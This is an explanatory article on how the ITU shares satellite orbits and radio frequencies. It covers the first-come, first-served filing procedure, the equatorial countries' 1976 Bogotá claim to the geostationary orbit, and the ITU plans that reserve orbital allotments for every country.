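# First-come claims and equitable access to satellite orbits and radio frequencies

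## How orbits and radio frequencies are shared, and what a first claim confers

A satellite needs an orbit and radio frequencies on which it can communicate with the ground without harmful interference from other transmitters. No country owns these orbits or frequencies, and governments share them through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency whose member states agree the treaty rules on radio frequencies and associated orbits. For most satellites, the working rule since the 1960s has been first come, first served, meaning that a government that files later for the same frequencies must accommodate one that filed earlier. Countries that could not yet launch satellites objected because they feared that the good orbits and frequencies would be taken by the time they could. How far that fear is justified depends on what a filing gives its holder and whether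 the filing ever expires.

### Why the resource is scarce

The higher a satellite flies, the longer it takes to circle the Earth. At about 35,786 km above the equator, one orbit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth, so the satellite stays over the same point on the ground and a fixed dish can stay aimed at it. This is possible on only one circle, the geostationary orbit. Rao and Szumilo (2026), in *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit*, treat it as a one-dimensional resource because longitude alone identifies a satellite's place.

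The geostationary orbit is some 265,000 km round, and each degree of longitude along it spans about 740 km. Satellites could sit much closer than that without touching, but they must be spaced further apart to avoid radio interference. A dish on the ground collects signals from a cone of sky whose width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter. At 12 GHz, a television frequency with a wavelength of 2.5 cm, a 60 cm household dish has a cone about 3 degrees wide. If a second satellite one degree away transmits on the same frequency to the same region, the dish picks up both signals, which degrades the picture. Interference also occurs on the upward path, because a ground station aimed at one satellite sends some of its power toward the neighbouring ones.

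So the orbit has no fixed number of places. A 2.4 m dish narrows the cone to less than a degree. Neighbouring satellites can divide the band or point their beams at different continents, and operators often keep more than one satellite within the same degree. Each of these measures requires someone to spend money or give up capacity, and the filing rules largely determine who must do so.

Demand is also uneven. If its signal must arrive at least 5 degrees above the horizon, a satellite can serve ground up to about 76 degrees of arc from the point beneath it. By Rao and Szumilo's formula, a town on the equator can use satellites along some 153 degrees of the circle, while a town at 60 degrees north can use about 123. They counted 321 commercial and 183 government satellites on the circle in 2021. The commercial ones occupied 189 of the 360 one-degree steps, and their number at a given longitude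 rose roughly in proportion to the income of the area they could serve from there. Long stretches over the oceans were empty. A latecomer can easily find a vacant longitude, but it is harder to find one that gives a good view of its own territory without problems from neighbouring satellites.

Low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km, has more room, but a satellite there crosses the sky in minutes, so continuous service takes dozens to thousands of them. Interference is intermittent and occurs when satellites from two constellations line up as seen from one terminal and transmit on the same frequency. The terminal then receives both signals, and one operator has to switch to another satellite or temporarily give up part of the band. This happens more often as the number of satellites grows.

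The risk of collision also limits how orbits can be shared. Geostationary satellites all travel in the same direction at nearly the same speed, but low orbits cross one another at every angle, and closing speeds can exceed 10 km a second. In February 2009 a working Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, collided about 790 km up and left some two thousand pieces large enough to track. Debris at that height can stay up for decades and endangers any spacecraft that passes through it. The ITU's filing procedure covers only radio interference and sets no order of priority for physical space.

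### What the treaties provide

The legal starting point is the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* of 1967, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. Article I requires states to explore and use outer space for the benefit of all countries, whatever their economic or scientific development, and leaves every state free to use it "without discrimination of any kind, on a basis of equality". Article II bars states from appropriating any part of it, whether by claiming sovereignty or "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A country keeps ownership of a satellite it launches (Article VIII) but does not come to own the place the satellite occupies. In 1976 several equatorial countries nevertheless claimed the orbit above their own territory, but their claim did not become the governing rule.

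Free use and a ban on ownership do not settle who gives way when two countries want the same spot. A 1978 US report, *SPS International Agreements*, traced the answer to habit. The first countries to launch asked nobody's permission and met no series of official protests, and it seemed common sense that a latecomer should have no priority over an earlier user. ITU practice with radio already followed the same pattern. By the time of the report, developing countries were trying to change the rule, which they thought favoured the technologically advanced.

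Article 44 of the ITU Constitution now reflects their concern. Member states "shall bear in mind" that radio frequencies and their associated orbits, including the geostationary orbit, are "limited natural resources". States must use these resources rationally, efficiently and economically, so that countries or groups of countries "may have equitable access" to both, with allowance for developing countries' special needs and for some countries' "geographical situation". They must also try to use the minimum spectrum their services need.

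The article gives latecomers little assurance. It sets no share for any country and offers no remedy to one that is crowded out. Equitable access is to come about "in conformity with the provisions of the Radio Regulations", which for most satellite bands work on a first-come, first-served basis.

### Allocation, allotment and assignment

The Radio Regulations are binding rules that ITU member states revise every few years at a world radiocommunication conference. The version agreed in 2023 took effect in January 2025, and the Dutch government publishes its English text as the ITU's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023). The regulations use three similar-sounding terms that have different meanings.

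Conferences make allocations, which open a band of frequencies to a type of service, such as satellite broadcasting or radio astronomy. The Regulations define more than forty such services, and an allocation may differ between three large regions of the world. Conferences also make allotments, which reserve a particular channel in an agreed plan for use in one or more named countries. Governments make assignments, which permit one station to use a particular frequency.

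In some frequency bands, the member states have reserved a share for every country through plans of allotments or assignments. Outside those plans, a country has to file for the frequencies and orbits it wants to use.

### How a filing becomes a protected right

Only governments can file for an orbital position. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for what their companies do in space, and a company that wants a position has to persuade its national regulator to send a request to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's permanent office for radio matters. The request sets out the orbit, the frequencies, the power levels and the area the satellite will serve. The filing's priority date is the day the Bureau receives complete information. That date fixes the filing's place in the queue and starts a seven-year time limit. Transmitting before filing "shall, in no way, afford any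 priority".

The Bureau checks the request against the table of allocations and works out which other countries' satellites might suffer or cause interference. It then publishes the request, with the names of those countries, in a regular circular. It has four months to do so, though it may overrun if it explains why. For geostationary satellites, a government that thinks the Bureau wrongly left it off the list has another four months to ask for inclusion. (The Bureau also charges for this work, and cancels the publication if the fee does not arrive.)

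In the next step, coordination, each government on the list has four months from publication to agree, or to refuse and supply the data on its own assignments that justify the refusal. Those assignments can be for planned satellites as well as working ones, provided their filings came first. A government that doesn't reply can lose the right to complain of interference from the new satellite. In a geostationary case, this happens if the applicant asks the Bureau for help and the government still hasn't replied after the Bureau writes to it, waits 30 days, sends a reminder and waits 15 more. Between two low-orbit systems subject to coordination, missing the original four months is enough. Presumably this is hardest for ministries with few satellite engineers.

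After a refusal, both sides must make "every possible mutual effort" to overcome the difficulty. The ITU explains in a guide to its rules for space services that the intention is to ease the newcomer's entry, with concessions even from a country that was first in line. If the two still disagree, the Bureau assesses the interference and reports its findings to them, but it cannot impose a settlement.

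The filing government then notifies the Bureau of the assignments it means to use, no earlier than three years before they enter service. The Bureau examines notices in the order it receives them. It checks whether each assignment fits the allocations and whether the necessary coordination is complete. Where coordination failed, it assesses how likely harmful interference is. If its findings are favourable, it enters the assignment in the Master International Frequency Register, or Master Register. Entry brings a "right to international recognition", which under the Regulations means only that other governments must take the assignment into account when they make their own, to avoid harmful interference.

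A satellite must bring the filed frequencies into use within seven years of the priority date. In the geostationary orbit, this means keeping a satellite that can work on those frequencies at the filed position for 90 continuous days. For a low-orbit communications constellation, one satellite in one of the filed orbital planes for 90 days is enough, even if the filing describes thousands. In certain bands, deployment milestones now apply to the rest. If no satellite is in place in time, the Bureau cancels the filing after a warning.

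Such expiries are routine. The ITU's *Application of Nos. 11.44/11.44.1 of the Radio Regulations* (2024) is a circular covering only the networks whose seven years would end in the second half of 2025. The Radio Regulations Board, the elected panel that decides contested cases, can extend the limit at a government's request. At the Board's November 2024 meeting, the director of the Bureau drew attention to the many requests for extensions, according to the minutes (ITU (2024)).

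### Two countries, two degrees apart

Suppose that country A's complete filing reaches the Bureau in January of year 0. It covers a satellite at 60° East with an uplink at 14 GHz and a downlink at 11.5 GHz, frequencies that are outside the reserved plans. In January of year 2, country B files for 62° East, on the same frequencies and for nearly the same region. A's filing still counts, even though A has no satellite yet and has not ordered one.

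In these bands the Regulations set a threshold of 6 degrees of separation, beyond which the Bureau judges interference by a separate test. Satellites may operate closer together, and often do, but at 2 degrees B should expect to find A on its list. The Bureau publishes B's request in May of year 2, and A objects by September. B then has to find a way of operating that A will accept. It can lower its power, reshape its beams, make its customers buy larger dishes or stay off part of the band. It can also move, but that restarts the process with a new date of receipt, and other countries may have filed in the meantime.

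A owes B a genuine effort to coordinate, and because A's satellite is still being designed, A could adjust it fairly cheaply. A could also stall, and the coordination rules contain no penalty for doing so.

B may decide to go ahead anyway. It notifies its assignments, but the Bureau finds that they are likely to cause harmful interference to A's planned satellite and returns the notice. If B resubmits the notice, declares that it tried to reach agreement and insists on registration, the Bureau must enter the assignments in the Master Register with a note naming A. B launches in year 5 and operates without trouble while 60° East is empty. If A's satellite arrives in year 6 and suffers interference from B's, B must eliminate it immediately. If the two cannot resolve the matter, the Board can cancel B's entry, so anyone lending money for B's satellite would want to know how likely A is to launch.

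If A never launches and the Board grants no extension, A's filing lapses in January of year 7. The Bureau then reviews the finding that counted against B. If B has held back its own launch, it still has until January of year 9. B has lost no formal rights, but it has spent five years negotiating around a satellite that did not exist, and may have designed its own with less power than it needed. A can file again for 60° East, but its new filing will rank behind B's.

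Suppose instead that A does launch, and its satellite reaches 60° East in year 6 and stays for the required 90 days. A has then met the seven-year limit, and the period of operation it wrote on its notice now applies. This period may not exceed the one for which A designed the network; in this example, it is 15 years. Under the ITU's *Resolution 4 (Rev.WRC-03)* (2003), frequency assignments in orbit "shall not be considered perpetual", and on the face of it A's ends in year 21.

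But if A asks for a longer period more than three years before the current one expires, and leaves the other basic characteristics unchanged, the Bureau must amend the date as requested. A can also replace the satellite during the period. A footnote to the resolution allows one "space station" to consist of several satellites in succession, as long as they have identical basic characteristics and only one operates at a time. For example, a second satellite could take over in year 21 and a third in year 36. A can also use a newer design in the same position if it begins coordination at least three years before the period expires and the Bureau finds that the replacement doesn't raise anyone else's risk of interference. The resolution sets no maximum number of renewals.

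A gap in service doesn't necessarily end the claim. If the first satellite fails in year 12, A can suspend the assignment and has up to three years to bring it back into use, provided it reports the suspension within six months. Reporting later shortens the three years, and A loses the assignment if it waits more than 21 months to report.

### What the claimant holds

A has acquired protection from interference. Governments that file later must design their satellites to avoid interfering with A's signals on the frequencies and in the manner A recorded. A does not own 60° East, however. Country C could station a satellite at the same longitude, at a safe distance and on different frequencies, and A could not object on the basis of its entry in the Master Register. Rao and Szumilo describe the geostationary orbit as a governed common-pool resource, which users share under rules although one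 user's gain can be another's loss. The ITU's procedure puts no market price on a longitude. A's satellite company has narrower rights than A, because it holds only what its own government has licensed it to use.

Henri (2014), then head of the ITU's space services department, said in his lecture *Orbit/Spectrum International Regulatory Framework* that the right to use frequencies and an orbit comes from negotiating with the governments whose own use of them is at stake. He thought the procedure efficient "if applied correctly", meaning that governments should file only for genuine requirements.

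Member states have also tried to keep the right from becoming ownership. An ITU resolution on equal access provides that registration gives no country "any permanent priority" and must not obstruct other countries' systems. Countries already on the register are to take all practicable measures to help newcomers, especially developing countries. These provisions are hard to enforce. When a period of operation runs out, the Bureau invites the government to cancel the assignment. If the government doesn't reply within three months, ITU Resolution 4 requires the Bureau to insert a symbol in the remarks column of the Master Register. If the Bureau suspects that a satellite is no longer there, it can ask the government for an explanation and then send two reminders, but it needs a decision by the Board to cancel the entry without the government's consent. Until the Board decides, the entry continues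 to count against later filings.

The legal case for treating an endlessly renewable claim as appropriation "by means of use", which Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids, looks weak. The claim protects its holder only from interference, other satellites may share the longitude, and the claim lapses if the holder leaves the frequencies unused for too long. The economic case is harder to dismiss. An orbital position and its frequencies do not wear out, so even after a satellite retires, another country gets a turn only if some rule ends the first holder's claim.

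The conference that revised Resolution 4 in 2003 accepted that limited periods would serve equitable access. It declined to fix one because operators need time to recover large investments and no single period would suit every system. Instead, it left governments to propose their own. A country that builds its first satellite in year 30 will therefore find A's second satellite at 60° East, with six years left to run and A allowed to replace it, and have to design around a claim that A filed in year 0.

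## The equatorial countries' claim to the geostationary orbit

At the UN General Assembly in October 1975, Colombia claimed the stretch of the geostationary orbit above its territory. It repeated the claim a year later, when Ecuador and Panama took similar positions. At the end of November 1976, it hosted a five-day meeting of equatorial countries to agree on a common position. Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire signed the resulting Bogotá Declaration, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, publishes in English as the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976). The signature page in *SPS International Agreements* lists Brazil's delegate as an observer, although many accounts count Brazil as an eighth signatory.

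By 1977 the orbit held about a hundred satellites, according to *Satellite Power System (SPS) International Agreements* (Grove, 1978), a study for the US Department of Energy. Indonesia was the only one of the seven signatories with a satellite of its own, which NASA had launched in July 1976. The signatories complained that industrialized countries had "an apparent monopoly" of the orbit and that the ITU's remedies were impracticable and unfair.

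### Territory over land, common heritage over the sea

The signatories declared that the orbit above their land, islands and territorial seas was part of their national territory. Anyone keeping a satellite there would need permission from the country beneath, separate from ITU coordination, and would have to operate it under that country's law. The signatories likened this permission to a government's right to license a fixed radio station on its own soil. They also held that satellites already in place had acquired no rights by being there, and that satellites in other orbits could pass over freely.

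By contrast, the signatories proposed that the arc above the open sea be the "common heritage of mankind", with international agencies regulating its use for everyone's benefit. Nearly four-fifths of the equator crosses water, so this rule would have covered most of the orbit even with generous territorial seas. The signatories did not name the agencies or set out who would get a position, for how long, or whether anyone would pay.

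For orbital positions over land, the claim would have left many latecomers worse off, because sovereignty, unlike an ITU filing, does not lapse if no satellite arrives in time. Egypt, which lies due north of Zaire, Uganda and Kenya, would have needed permission from one of them to place a satellite at its own longitude, however early it filed. In February 1978, Egypt's delegate told the UN's space committee that no country had exclusive sovereignty over any part of outer space.

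### The argument from gravity

The signatories argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, and therefore belongs to the Earth and not to outer space. They added that ITU members had called the orbit a limited natural resource in their 1973 convention, and that UN resolutions recognize each country's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources.

The physics does not support the first step of the argument. A satellite stays over one point on the equator when its distance *r* from the Earth's centre satisfies *r*³ = *GMT*²/4π², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Earth and *T* the time the Earth takes to turn once. That gives about 42,164 km, or 35,786 km above the equator. *M* is the mass of the whole planet, so the orbit above Colombia depends on Canada's mass as well as Colombia's. The same gravity keeps the Moon and every other satellite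 of the Earth in orbit.

Local differences in gravity have a small effect on geostationary satellites, but they do not support the claim. They make an uncontrolled satellite drift back and forth around one of two longitudes, near 75° East and 105° West, both of which are over ocean. *The Geostationary Orbit* (Georgetown Space Law Group, 1984) notes that the Moon and the Sun also disturb satellites, and that each satellite needs fuel to hold its position. It concludes that no region of space is "the" geostationary orbit, because an orbit is a path and not a place. Some governments made a similar point against the Declaration. But operators routinely keep satellites close to one longitude for years, and the ITU accepts filings for particular longitudes, so a stretch of the orbit is definite enough to claim. The signatories still needed to show that it belonged to the country underneath.

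The resolutions on natural resources confirm a state's rights over resources it already has, so anyone relying on them must first establish that the orbit is national territory, which was the point in dispute. Opponents also objected that the General Assembly had never defined natural resources. Grove argued that calling the orbit a natural resource could help the satellite powers. He wrote that there was some authority for the view that the treaty ban on appropriating space does not extend to natural resources. If so, the label made it easier to defend keeping a satellite in one position for 30 years.

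### The missing boundary

The second argument relied on a gap in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which does not say where outer space begins. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) had discussed the question for years without agreement. The declaration's signatories concluded that nobody could prove the orbit was in outer space, and that Article II, the treaty's ban on national appropriation, therefore did not apply to it.

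The Soviet Union answered in June 1977 with a working paper for COPUOS, which *SPS International Agreements* reproduces in part. The paper described the orbit as inseparable from outer space and subject to the whole treaty. It said that a country does not come to own a position by putting a satellite there, and that all states have an equal right to use the orbit. The United States told a COPUOS subcommittee the following February that the claim had no scientific basis. Grove relied on custom: satellites had been crossing over other countries since the start of the space age, mostly at far lower altitudes, and no government before Colombia seems to have said that they were anywhere but in outer space.

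This reply seems decisive. Although the boundary of outer space was uncertain, the serious proposals placed it hundreds of times closer to the ground than the geostationary orbit. The signatories had also weakened their case by allowing other satellites to pass "through their outer space". *SPS International Agreements* observes that they claimed nothing on either side of the orbit. National territory would therefore have ended in the upper atmosphere and begun again at 35,786 km, with tens of thousands of kilometres of free space in between.

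Some of the declaration's signatories could argue more simply that they had never accepted the treaty. Colombia, Congo and Kenya had not signed it, and Indonesia and Zaire had signed but not ratified it. Brazil, Ecuador and Uganda were bound by it. But a country that is free of a ban on claiming territory still needs some ground for its claim. Opponents said that only effective occupation would do, and none of the signatories occupied the orbit above its land. This argument was awkward for the satellite powers, because they were the ones occupying the orbit and Article II rules out occupation as a basis for ownership.

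### First come, first served as appropriation

The signatories' third complaint was that that occupation amounted to national appropriation. They wrote that the powers had carried out a "technological partition of the orbit" under the name of non-appropriation.

France's representative had made a similar argument in COPUOS in 1969, saying that a geostationary satellite in effect occupies a privileged part of space and that the state responsible should accept certain rules in return. The US representative, Herbert Reis, replied on 31 July, eleven days after Apollo 11 landed, that using a good orbit was no more an appropriation than landing on a good spot on the Moon. But the Apollo crew left after less than a day, while a satellite may hold its position for a decade or more and then be replaced there by its owner's next one. Grove accepted that 30 years in one place might be long enough to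 give an occupation the "sense of permanence" that appropriation requires, though he thought other considerations kept it from being appropriation.

The complaint had some merit, even if existing law leaned the other way, but the equatorial countries' remedy was flawed. Article II bars appropriation by claim of sovereignty as plainly as appropriation by use. If long occupation is wrong because it shuts others out, the natural response is to limit how long anyone may stay. Giving the position permanently to the country beneath it would shut others out more completely. Brazil, the observer at Bogotá, made the same complaint without the territorial claim. In July 1977 it warned COPUOS that first-come occupation could in some cases amount to annexing a point in space, and it favoured a special legal regime for the orbit.

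Governments on both sides of the Cold War rejected the sovereignty claim. Grove lists the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Iran and Mexico among the states that opposed it in COPUOS, and one delegation called the idea absurd. Many of the same governments were more receptive to the equatorial countries' grievance. Belgium said that their concerns were not absurd and deserved careful study, Britain favoured sharing the orbit's benefits equitably, and Mexico wanted rules that took account of their "special interests".

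### Reservations and a new phrase

The claimants took their case to the ITU within weeks. At the end of its February 1977 conference, they stated for the record that they were not bound by any decision to place satellites above their territory, and that such satellites needed their permission. That June, COPUOS allowed Colombia and Ecuador, which were not yet members, to address it. The committee then asked its legal subcommittee to "bear in mind" questions about the orbit, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1977). The subcommittee still had the subject on its agenda more than two decades later.

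Colombia tried to act on the claim at least once. In the early 1980s it refused on grounds of sovereignty to coordinate a satellite with the United States, which launched it anyway in 1983. *Equitable Access To Space*, a 2002 column by Oberst, then a communications lawyer in Brussels, describes the dispute. In 1982 a UN conference on outer space sided with the powers on the law, declaring that the orbit came under the Outer Space Treaty and was free for all states to use. It also said that developing countries should not have to make imprudent investments just to secure a stake in the orbit.

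The equatorial countries did better with the ITU's treaty. The 1973 convention provided for countries to have equitable access "according to their needs and the technical facilities at their disposal", which favored those that already had such facilities. At Nairobi in 1982, the members replaced this wording with a reference to the special needs of developing countries and the geographical situation of particular countries, which is now in Article 44 of the ITU Constitution. An equatorial government could read "geographical situation" as a reference to its position under the orbit, but the phrase could equally describe a far-northern country, where less of the orbit is visible, or an archipelago, where cables would be expensive.

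The ambiguity remains. Colombia's 1991 constitution lists its segment of the orbit as part of the country. ITU records show that Colombia reaffirmed its 1979 and 2007 reservations at the ITU's 2015 conference. In reply, 17 states, including the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain, declared that they could not recognize the Bogotá claims and that "geographical situation" gave nobody preferential rights to the orbit.

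### The agreement of 2000

In 1996 Colombia gave the COPUOS legal subcommittee a paper on principles for managing geostationary positions and frequencies. The subcommittee could not agree to endorse it, but the paper was received more favourably than the Declaration had been. Russia, whose Soviet predecessor had led the criticism in 1977, said in a later session that the paper raised very important questions, according to a United Nations summary record. On 31 March 2000 the subcommittee adopted a compromise text.

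In *Algunos aspectos relativos a la utilización de la órbita geoestacionaria*, the Spanish version of the United Nations text, the delegates acknowledged that first come, first served may put developing countries at a disadvantage, especially those with no access to the orbit yet. They added that the coordination procedures meant to correct this were not necessarily satisfactory. Their main recommendation was that when a country that already has access and a developing or other country seeking it make "comparable requests", the country with access should take all practicable steps to let the other have equitable access.

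In the earlier example, countries A and B wanted positions two degrees apart. If A already had satellites and B had none, A would now be under some political pressure to redesign its network or move. But the delegates did not define a comparable request, and A could argue that B's was not comparable because it arrived two years later. They also told newcomers to file under the ordinary ITU rules, which put A first. In return for the text, those who wanted more accepted that the subcommittee would keep the item on its agenda but convene no further working group on equitable access unless something new justified one.

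The UN Information Service's *UN Outer Space Legal Subcommittee Concludes Thirty-Ninth Session in Vienna* (2000) described the agreement as the culmination of long-standing discussions. Some delegations later called the agreement an important basis for applying the principle of equity.

### Colombia's proposals of 2002

Two years later Colombia put much more specific ideas to the ITU, this time about the filing procedure. The timing was good because by December 2001 the ITU had a record backlog of 1,409 satellite filings, many of them speculative, and took almost three years to process one. ITU members had also just asked its technical bodies to consider how to put the treaty principles on orbit and spectrum into practice.

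Oberst describes four of the proposals. A country with no registered satellite network would get priority over other countries. A country whose filing had been cancelled could not file for the same position again. The ITU would refuse new filings from a country that delayed coordination without good reason, and from one that let its companies break ITU rules.

Other governments responded with "considerable interest and concern", and most of the concern was about priority for newcomers. If a new filing could move ahead of earlier ones, no operator could be sure what constraints its satellite would face, and lenders might withhold funds until the whole ITU process was over. Oberst thought that such a preference might also breach the Outer Space Treaty's rule against discrimination. That is doubtful, because ITU members have already agreed to take developing countries' special needs into account.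 The financing objection is more serious. Limiting each country to one use of the priority would reduce the uncertainty, but a small country could still let a foreign company use it.

The ban on refiling and the penalty for delay are easier to defend. Together they would have discouraged country A from stalling country B and then filing again for 60° East. Critics asked how the ITU would decide that a delay was unjustified, and doubted that governments would let it judge them. Oberst thought most of the package had no chance of being adopted, and neither measure is in the Radio Regulations today.

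### What the claim achieved

Oberst thought that governments had to debate the Declaration but did not take it seriously. Legally, this view is hard to dispute. The United States launched despite Colombia's refusal, and under ITU rules a country has no say over a satellite merely because the satellite is overhead.

The Georgetown Space Law Group saw the claim as a symptom of developing countries' frustration and thought it a mistake to dismiss it as an aberration. The group warned that a quarrel over the orbit could spread to other dealings between rich and poor countries. The change of wording in 1982 and the agreement of 2000 fit this reading. The 1982 phrase about geography is hard to explain without the equatorial countries' campaign, and the 2000 agreement came directly from Colombia's paper.

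The equity agenda predates the campaign, however. The ITU's resolution against permanent priority dates from 1971, and its members wrote equitable access into their convention in 1973, in a provision that the Bogotá signatories quoted. Neither of the later texts gave any filing higher priority. The territorial claim may even have slowed progress, because the satellite powers could easily rebut it and became wary of any wording that might seem to concede it. Developing countries won more at the ITU's planning conferences of 1977 and 1985–88, where they demanded a reserved share for every country, equatorial or not.

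## Reserving a share for every country

At the planning conferences, ITU members set aside an orbital position and some frequencies for every country, including those with no prospect of launching a satellite. These agreements are called a priori plans because members assign the shares before anyone needs them. Three appendices to the Radio Regulations contain the plans, all for the geostationary orbit. Appendix 30 covers satellites that broadcast television to homes, and Appendix 30A covers the feeder links that carry the programmes up to them. Appendix 30B covers the fixed-satellite service, which connects dishes at fixed points on the ground and carries telephone calls, data and television. The plans are the main reform that developing countries won, but they cover only certain frequency bands.

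### The argument over planning

The ITU's 1971 resolution against permanent priority set no date for an early user's priority to end. A second 1971 resolution envisaged plans for all the satellite broadcasting bands, according to the ITU's *Final Report* (1996), a rapporteur's review of the rules on orbits and frequencies. In 1979 the members reaffirmed the first resolution and called for a conference on the geostationary orbit. The conference's purpose was to guarantee equitable access "in practice" (quoted in Smith, 1984, *Space WARC 1985*).

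Developing countries could see the orbit filling up. Smith counted 115 working satellites in the orbit in 1984 and another 160 in planning. By then, operators could hold satellites in position precisely enough that there was physical room for about 1,800, but some stretches of the orbit were far more useful than others. The most crowded stretches were over the oceans, where one satellite can link two continents, and opposite North America.

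Few developing countries had satellites of their own. Two that did, India and Indonesia, had trouble coordinating them with the earlier systems of INTELSAT, the consortium of governments that carried most international satellite traffic, and Intersputnik, its Soviet counterpart. In *The Role of International Satellite Networks*, a 1984 paper on US strategy for the coming conference, Dizard noted that the parties resolved both cases. But the disputes strengthened the developing countries' belief that access would become harder.

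The United States and other developed countries wanted to keep the existing procedure. The same lawyer, who had by then advised the US delegation, sets out their reasons in a later study, *International Regulation of Satellite Telecommunications After the Space WARC* (Smith, 1989). They argued that a plan would waste capacity on countries that did not need it or could not use it. It would also be based on the technology of the year delegates drew it up, although it might stay in force for decades. Engineers were fitting more and more traffic into the same orbit and spectrum, and the developed countries thought this progress would guarantee access for everyone.

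Dizard also pointed out that most countries reached satellites through INTELSAT, which had 110 members and served 175 countries and territories. He estimated that no more than a tenth of the ITU's 159 members needed positions of their own or would in the foreseeable future. He argued that a plan would therefore reserve capacity for countries such as Belize, Nepal and the Gambia, which had no foreseeable plans for a national satellite. He suggested assigning positions to INTELSAT and similar organizations first and fitting in individual countries' needs afterwards.

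This was a good description of how poor countries made international calls in 1984, but it was weaker as a guarantee. Dizard acknowledged that a small group of industrial countries dominated INTELSAT's decisions, and the organization itself could change. It became a private company in July 2001, according to Copiz's *Scarcity in Space* (2002). Dizard also conceded that the existing procedures gave newcomers too little assurance and that the United States would have to offer something.

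### Television: the plans of 1977 and 1983

By then the ITU had two plans for television. Delegates agreed the first in 1977, for Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific, with orbital positions mostly 6 degrees apart. The ITU's rapporteur reported in 1996 that, with a few exceptions, each country in Europe, Africa and the neighbouring parts of Asia received five channels. Most countries in the rest of Asia and the Pacific received at least four. Each satellite's beam was to cover one country. This made equal shares easier to negotiate and fitted a 1971 rule that protects countries from unwanted broadcasts by requiring satellites to send as little power as practicable over foreign territory.

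Governments in the Americas put off their own plan until 1983, and they did not divide the channels equally. The status report ITU (2023) prepared for its governing council lists sixteen entries for the United States, in eight closely spaced pairs, nine for Brazil, and one each for most small Caribbean states. Several neighbours, including Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela at 115.2° West, have entries at the same longitude, so one satellite could in principle serve them all.

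| Plan | Agreed | Down from the satellite | Up to the satellite | Typical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting, Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific | 1977; uplinks in 1988 | 11.7–12.5 GHz in Europe, Africa and neighbouring parts of Asia; 11.7–12.2 GHz elsewhere | 17.3–18.1 GHz; also 14.5–14.8 GHz outside Europe | Four or five channels at first |
| Broadcasting, the Americas | 1983 | 12.2–12.7 GHz | 17.3–17.8 GHz | From one entry to sixteen |
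| Fixed service, worldwide | 1988 | 4.50–4.80, 10.70–10.95 and 11.20–11.45 GHz | 6.725–7.025 and 12.75–13.25 GHz | One position with 800 MHz each way |

The warning about frozen technology proved correct for the 1977 plan, which was designed for analogue television and household dishes at least 90 cm wide. It therefore specified very powerful satellites, with an average signal of about 64 dBW, equivalent to a 2.5-million-watt transmitter radiating evenly in all directions. These satellites were expensive, and a national audience was often too small to pay for one. A country that wanted to leave its planned position had to cut its signal by 8 dB, to about a sixth of the power.

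In the late 1980s broadcasters began avoiding the plan by using the unplanned fixed-service bands. Receivers had improved, so a weaker satellite in those bands could reach homes across a whole region and offer many more channels. By 1996 most satellite television used the unplanned bands, and the planned ones were largely empty.

The rapporteur found that in 17 years operators had built only four systems to the plan's original specifications, with a total of 21 channels. They served France, Germany, Britain and Japan, and only the Japanese system was likely to operate beyond 1996. Seven other systems, with 104 channels, were due to be operating in the planned bands by the end of that year. Their governments had obtained modifications to the plan so that the systems could, for example, cover a region, use smaller dishes or transmit digitally.

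The plan allowed for new technology, but mostly for governments that were ready to negotiate a change. In 2000 the members redesigned it for digital television and smaller dishes, and raised the basic share to ten channels in Europe, Africa and neighbouring parts of Asia, and to twelve elsewhere. They also created a separate List for additional uses, which are networks that a government wants on top of its share or with different characteristics.

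The plan for the Americas had a better start. In 1994 DirecTV began broadcasting to US homes from 101° West, one of the country's eight pairs of positions. The United States had opposed planning in general, but it had a large national market and enough channels at each position to make a satellite profitable, both of which most countries in the 1977 plan lacked.

### The compromise of 1985–88

Delegates from more than a hundred countries met in Geneva for six weeks in 1985 and another six in 1988. They reserved a share for every country in some fixed-service bands where few satellites yet operated. They left the busiest bands, including most of those that INTELSAT and national operators used, under first come, first served. For some of the bands without reserved shares, they added meetings where several governments could coordinate at once.

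Planning the busy bands would have required moving satellites already in service or fitting the new shares around them. Henri's argument that coordination is efficient was another reason to keep it in those bands. Developing countries seem to have lost interest in further planning. In 1996 the ITU's rapporteur saw no need or desire to plan the remaining broadcasting bands, because a plan would guarantee easy access only for the kinds of system delegates could foresee.

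In the planned bands, every member received at least one allotment, consisting of a nominal orbital position, 800 MHz in each direction and a service area limited to its own territory. To keep idle allotments from obstructing real satellites, the conference also gave each one a predetermined arc within which its position could shift. Until a country began designing its satellite, the position could move up to 10 degrees either way to make room for others. The margin shrank to 5 degrees during design and to zero once the satellite was operating. An unused allotment at 28° East could have been moved anywhere between 18° and 38°, as long as it still had a usable view of the country. This guaranteed the holder access without tying up one exact longitude, which answered part of the American objection.

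The 1996 review called the plan "very rigid" and very difficult to apply to real systems. For example, a country that wanted something different from its allotment could normally serve only its own territory, and it generally had to convert at least part of the allotment first. This restriction appears in an older definition in Appendix 30B, which ITU reproduces in a document for its 2023 conference.

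The members rewrote the procedures in 2007 to improve efficiency and catch up with technology, according to an ITU presentation. They dropped the predetermined arc and made it easier to register "additional systems", which can serve several countries and need not replace the filer's own allotment. The revised rules took effect on 17 November 2007, according to ITU's *Appendix 30B FSS Plan*.

### What Malawi's allotment is worth

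Malawi's allotment is at 28° East, almost overhead. It includes 300 MHz in each direction in the lower bands (4.5 to 7 GHz) and 500 MHz in the upper bands (10.7 to 13.25 GHz). At two bits a second per hertz, a reasonable rate for modern equipment, that comes to about 1.6 gigabits a second each way for the whole country.

Before Malawi can operate a satellite under its allotment, it has to convert the allotment into an assignment by sending the Radiocommunication Bureau the characteristics of the planned satellite. The Bureau checks these against the other allotments and against the List, which holds the assignments governments have obtained in the planned bands. Once Malawi's assignment is on the List, it is protected against systems submitted later, according to an ITU guide to the procedure. Malawi has eight years from its submission to bring the frequencies into use, and an ITU timetable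 allows up to three more if the launch fails.

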